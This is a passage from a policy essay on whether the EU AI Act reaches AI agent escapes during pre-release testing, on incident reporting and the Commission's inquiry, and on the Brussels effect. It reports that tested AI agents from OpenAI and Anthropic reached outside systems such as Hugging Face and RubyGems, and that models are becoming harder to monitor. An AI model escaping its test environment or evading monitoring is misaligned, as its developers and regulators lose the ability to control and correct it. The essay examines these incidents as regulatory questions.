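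The exception for real-world testing does not clearly solve the problem, even though Hugging Face's systems were real. Article 3(57) defines such testing as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulated environment, to gather data and check compliance. The Act also provides for written plans that set out where, on whom and for how long the testing will take place. OpenAI planned no such test. Anthropic's case is closer, because Faisal reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet, so part of the test took place in real conditions, but Anthropic did not intend to test its models on those organisations.

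A successful argument under the exception would remove the exclusion, but another provision would still have to bring the company under the Act. The output rule might do so if an agent's actions counted as output used in the Union, but that rule covers only systems, so it would not impose the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

The Commission also has a broader argument for those duties. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its large pre-training run. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8), since pre-training happens before release. The two are consistent if the duties begin when a provider places a model on the Union market, and the provider must then be able to show that it dealt with the risks throughout development. On that reading, the Commission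 could examine an escape that happened before release if the developer later released the model in Europe.

A developer that kept the model for internal use might never reach that point. The Commission's guidelines treat some internal use as placing on the market, for example when the use is essential to a service for third parties, but a test of hacking ability does not fit that description well. On this reading, the Act could fail to cover a model that its developer withheld from sale because it judged the model too dangerous.

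Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts disagree on how far the AI Office can use its powers over models that companies are still testing. Gori attributes the difficulty to the Act's design as product legislation. Under EU product liability law, a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. For AI, Gori asks whether it should be enough that a company did not want an escape, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent one. The second approach seems better suited to agents, since a developer can foresee that a model under test may try to escape.

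The Commission may not need to prove that an escape itself brought a model under the Act. Citing a Bloomberg report, Stanciuc (2026) writes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that officials could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If a model was already on the market, its escape would then be evidence that the provider had breached an existing duty. This case is stronger than one based on effects alone, but it would not cover a model that had never reached the market.

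The companies could also argue that a fine for these events would be retroactive. The Hugging Face incident took place in July, and Faisal reports that Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The duties already applied then, but the Commission gained its power to fine only on 2 August. It would have a stronger case if it found failures in risk assessment or security that continued after that date.

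The available remedies are also poorly suited to testing, since restricting or recalling a model does little if nobody outside the company uses it. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin warned in Soares's article that a provider could say it had shut down one model and moved to another. Pandit suggests clarifying what safeguards regulators could require, potentially including limits on internet access until the provider fixes the problem. Pandit also suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their commitments in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents.

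### The unreported RubyGems incident

OpenAI's models had reached outside systems before the Hugging Face incident. In May 2026, its agents used RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the registry suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files. OpenAI told the news agency AFP that its systems had used the platform only to reach the internet for harmless tasks and to gather public information.

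Independent security researchers made the incident public in September. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report, although it had reported the Hugging Face breach. Soares says the Act required a report, but Euractiv notes that the Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be to require one.

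The definition in Article 3(49) may permit OpenAI's choice. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A four-day freeze on registrations is not irreversible, and whether the malicious files caused serious harm to property depends on facts that OpenAI and the researchers dispute. If the testing exclusion applies, there may have been no duty to report.

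OpenAI's report on Hugging Face does not settle that question, because a company may report an incident without accepting that it has to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If they are not, the AI Office would depend on outside researchers and on what companies volunteer, as it did with RubyGems.

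### The inquiry so far

Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding that the documents they had provided voluntarily were insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

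As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. Stanciuc reports that it was preparing to do so, possibly that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the replies. A decision on fines could take much longer. Christoph points to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, under which the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

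## The Brussels effect: whether EU rules spread through markets and imitation

The EU's limited power over companies abroad would matter less if they chose to follow its rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this spread of EU rules the Brussels effect. The Act applies to the Californian developer's sales of its recruiting agent in Milan, but no EU law requires the developer to give EU-style safeguards to customers in Texas whose rankings never reach Europe. If it does so anyway, that is a de facto Brussels effect. A de jure effect occurs when another state copies EU rules into its own law.

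### Bradford's conditions and cloud agents

In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), Bradford gives five conditions for EU rules to spread through markets: a large market, the capacity to regulate it, strict rules, targets that cannot easily leave, and products that are not worth making in separate versions for each region.

Market size is the easiest condition to establish for agents. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* places EU member states among the company's top markets for subscribers, developers and business customers. On regulatory capacity, Almada and Radu's *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024) credits the EU with hiring AI experts and having decades of product safety experience. That experience may help less with agents than with machinery, since an inspector may have to reconstruct what an agent did from its logs.

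Strictness matters because a company that meets the strictest rules can usually sell everywhere. Almada and Radu find the Act stricter than other countries' laws on prohibited practices, high-risk systems and models with systemic risk, but not on most other systems. The Act requires little of an agent that only books meetings beyond disclosing that it is AI, so there are few rules for such agents that could spread to other countries.

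Companies can move offices and money more easily than they can move their customers. Moving an agent's servers out of Europe would not free its provider from the Act. Almada and Radu point instead to the exemption for listed systems that pose no significant risk, which providers could use to avoid obligations because they decide for themselves whether it applies.

Cloud agents fit the last condition only partly. Training a separate model for Europe would be expensive, but a provider can switch features on or off by account. OpenAI did this with Dots, its personal agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers. At their launch on 29 September 2026, OpenAI excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom but admitted Business Premium customers everywhere, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous*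 (2026). EU rules that require changes to the model itself are therefore more likely to spread than rules a provider can meet with a setting or a notice.

### A forecast from the draft Act

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to the Commission's 2021 draft in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). They tentatively concluded that both kinds of Brussels effect were likely for parts of the Act.

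They describe two decisions that a company faces. It first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it decides whether to sell its EU-compliant version elsewhere too or build a separate one. It will sell a single version if

R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue the compliant version would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the part of its compliance costs that grows with those sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate version. F is the fixed cost of making the separate version comply with other countries' laws, and D is the cost of maintaining two products. The fixed cost of complying with EU law does not appear, because the company pays it either way.

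Offering a separate version in the EU costs the most when compliance changes something early in development, which Siegmann and Anderljung call "early forking". If an agent's provider had to change the training data, it would need two models to limit the change to Europe. If it only had to add a notice to the chat window, it could show the notice only in Europe at almost no cost, though showing it everywhere would also be cheap.

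Siegmann and Anderljung expected the clearest de facto effect among large US technology companies with high-risk systems, such as medical devices, some systems for managing workers, some legal technology and some biometric categorisation. They thought requirements on risk management, record-keeping and cybersecurity would spread more easily than others. They thought an effect was less likely for credit scoring and government systems, because those markets are more regional. For the general-purpose models that agents run on, they thought an effect likely in some cases, depending on the final text and on whether compliance required changes to pre-training.

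They described four channels for the de jure effect. Other states may use the Act as a blueprint, or the EU may promote its rules in international bodies. Companies that already comply may lobby their own governments for similar laws so that local rivals face the same costs. The EU may also attach conditions to trade, though they considered this implausible for the Act. They expected imitation mainly from the EU's close trading partners and thought it more likely in China than at the US federal level.

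Siegmann and Anderljung found the de jure effect even harder to predict than the de facto one, and were unsure what effect the prohibitions and transparency duties would have abroad. Their cost comparison assumes that a product that complies with EU law also complies with the law of every other country, and they acknowledge that conflicting foreign rules would weaken the effect.

### Arguments for a limited or harmful effect

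Alex Engler was more sceptical in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), which also assessed the draft. Engler expected a clear effect on AI in manufactured products, since running two production lines is expensive, but thought foreign companies, governments and standards bodies would help write the detailed rules. For services such as hiring, Engler distinguished platforms from local software. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from one worldwide network, so changes made for Europe would affect all of it. A developer that builds a separate hiring model for each client could follow the Act only for models used in the EU. It might keep logs for all its models, because they are cheap and useful, but drop costly human oversight outside the EU.

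Almada and Radu argue that most developers now build on components or models from a few large suppliers and can't easily create European versions of them. This weakens Engler's example, since one general-purpose model can rank candidates for every client. But their argument applies only to duties that a provider meets inside the model. The developer of a recruiting agent can still require a human to approve each rejection in Milan while letting the agent send rejections by itself in Dallas.

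Almada and Radu agree that the effect will be limited, but their main concern is that it would spread the Act's weaknesses in protecting fundamental rights. The EU had no general power to legislate on those rights, so it based the Act largely on its power over the internal market and used the methods of product safety. These methods treat risk as the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity, which works poorly for harms that build up from many small acts. An agent might cause such a harm by marking older applicants down slightly across thousands of vacancies. Companies may assume that a certified system respects people's rights, and states with little technical expertise may copy the Act's weaknesses along with its text. In that case, the spread of the EU's rules would weaken the values they were meant to promote.

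Almada and Radu consider the reply that the EU is not responsible for what other states do with its laws. They answer that the EU treaties require it to promote its values abroad, and that spreading those values was a stated aim of the Act. Another reply is that a country that doesn't copy the Act's product-safety model may have no law at all. Copying it could still improve protection there, although it might also make a better law seem unnecessary.

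### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented de facto effect involves watermarks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* explains that the company signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content and applies the marks worldwide, including in its coding agent, Claude Code. It adds the text watermark at the model level. Neither 2022 forecast covered this case, because the 2021 draft required disclosure but not machine-readable marks, but worldwide marking fits Siegmann and Anderljung's reasoning about costs. Legal caution may also explain part of it, since text written for a customer in Texas can end up in Munich.

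According to the research centre CREATe, small businesses and online communities have argued that Anthropic's marking may go beyond what the Act requires, and one developer has released a tool to remove it. If enough customers outside Europe objected to the marking, R₁ would fall and a separate version would become more attractive.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, about 190 organisations have signed the marking code, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their signatures don't show that they apply it outside Europe. OpenAI began adding Google's invisible watermark to its images in May 2026, before the Commission published the code, so the Act may not be the main cause.

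A separate code covers general-purpose models. OpenAI said in July 2025 that it intended to sign, Meta refused that month, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. All three offer models in Europe, so the Act already binds them, and the code is a way to show compliance. Signing it is therefore evidence of the Act's legal reach rather than of a Brussels effect. Even if a signatory uses the same safety procedures worldwide, the Act may not be the reason, because Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks for managing severe risks in 2023, before the Act became law.

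Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 47% of the firms citing the Act in a Thomson Reuters Foundation dataset of company disclosures are based outside the EU, and infers that they have no legal obligation to follow it. That does not follow, because the Act can apply to companies based elsewhere. The group is also small, at roughly 100 firms. Of the 2,973 companies in the dataset, 13% had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those cited the Act. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four assessed whether their AI could harm employees' rights. This is consistent with Almada and Radu's concern, but it does not show that the Act caused the neglect.

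Other companies changed or withheld their products in Europe, but mostly because of other laws. In 2024 Meta postponed its assistant, Meta AI, after talks with the Irish data protection authority, The Decoder reported. The version it later released handled only text and had not been trained on EU users' data, according to The Day After AI's *Meta AI Launches Across Europe with Text-Only Features for GDPR Compliance*. In June 2026, Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* announced that Apple would withhold its new assistant from iPhones and iPads in the EU but offer it on Macs there. Apple blames the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, which it says would force it to give rival assistants unsafe access to users' devices. Siegmann and Anderljung had expected companies to split their products by region under that law.

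GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) measured delays more systematically, covering 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% reached the EU later than the US or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. The report tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law, and finds no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any. However, the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

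The dataset covers models rather than agents, and some agents have arrived late in Europe. OpenAI's Operator, an early agent that used websites on a person's behalf, reached the UK before the EU in 2025. MSPowerUser's *ChatGPT's Operator, its new AI agent, is yet to launch in Europe* blames regulation but does not identify a law. OpenAI's dots reached Plus subscribers in the EU on 2 December 2026 (El Español, *OpenAI lanza sus 'dots' en Europa*, 2026) and in the UK on the same day (Tech.eu, *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK*, 2026). The AI Act is unlikely to explain that two-month delay, because it does not apply in the UK or Switzerland as domestic law and European business customers had access from the start.

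OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the company limited the launch to Pro subscribers partly because the agents use a lot of computing power, but this does not explain why European Pro subscribers had to wait. Competing agents from Meta and Anthropic had still not reached European consumers by 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*). Without a stated reason, their absence is not evidence about the Act either way.

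### Foreign laws and US pressure

Imitation by states is harder to trace than imitation by companies, because two legislatures may respond independently to the same problem. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is among the closest to the EU's approach. It places extra duties on "high-impact" AI and requires some foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and contains no fines. Canada's proposed law on high-impact systems lapsed in January 2025. Lewis Silkin's *AI report card update!* (2026) found that a year of promises in the UK had produced little binding legislation. China's labelling rules for AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the Act's.

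A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The law resembles the Act's rules for models with systemic risk, and Siegmann and Anderljung had thought EU rules might spread to US states, particularly California. But it also resembles what companies were already doing voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the Act and with companies' own frameworks, describes a "complex coevolution between governments and companies". That makes it doubtful that California simply copied Brussels.

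Because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules, large parts of the 2022 forecasts remain untested. The developer of a recruiting agent does not yet have to build a compliant version for Europe, so it has none to sell elsewhere. Foreign lawmakers who want to see whether the rules work must also wait. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) expects it to be years before anyone can assess the law's full impact, but says the Act could still become a benchmark for companies even if other countries do not copy it.

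US pressure could also weaken the effect. In August 2025 President Trump threatened additional tariffs on countries with digital taxes or rules on digital services and markets. No causal link has been proven between this threat and the Commission's postponement of the high-risk rules. The threat did not name the AI Act, and the Commission said it postponed the rules because technical standards were not ready. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026), published by a US think tank, argues that compliance costs and potential fines could deter American investment in AI and help China catch up. These costs arise mainly from the Act's legal reach over companies serving European customers, but political hostility may also discourage companies from applying EU rules at home. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, says that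 some US firms responded to earlier EU digital laws by changing only their European services. It still predicts that the Act will spread further, because running separate governance systems for different markets may prove too complex and legally risky.

Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington effect" was unlikely because they did not expect the US to pass stricter AI laws than the EU. Even without such laws, the US affected which AI models Europeans could use in 2026, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos for a time. GovAI concludes that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access to advanced AI than regulation.
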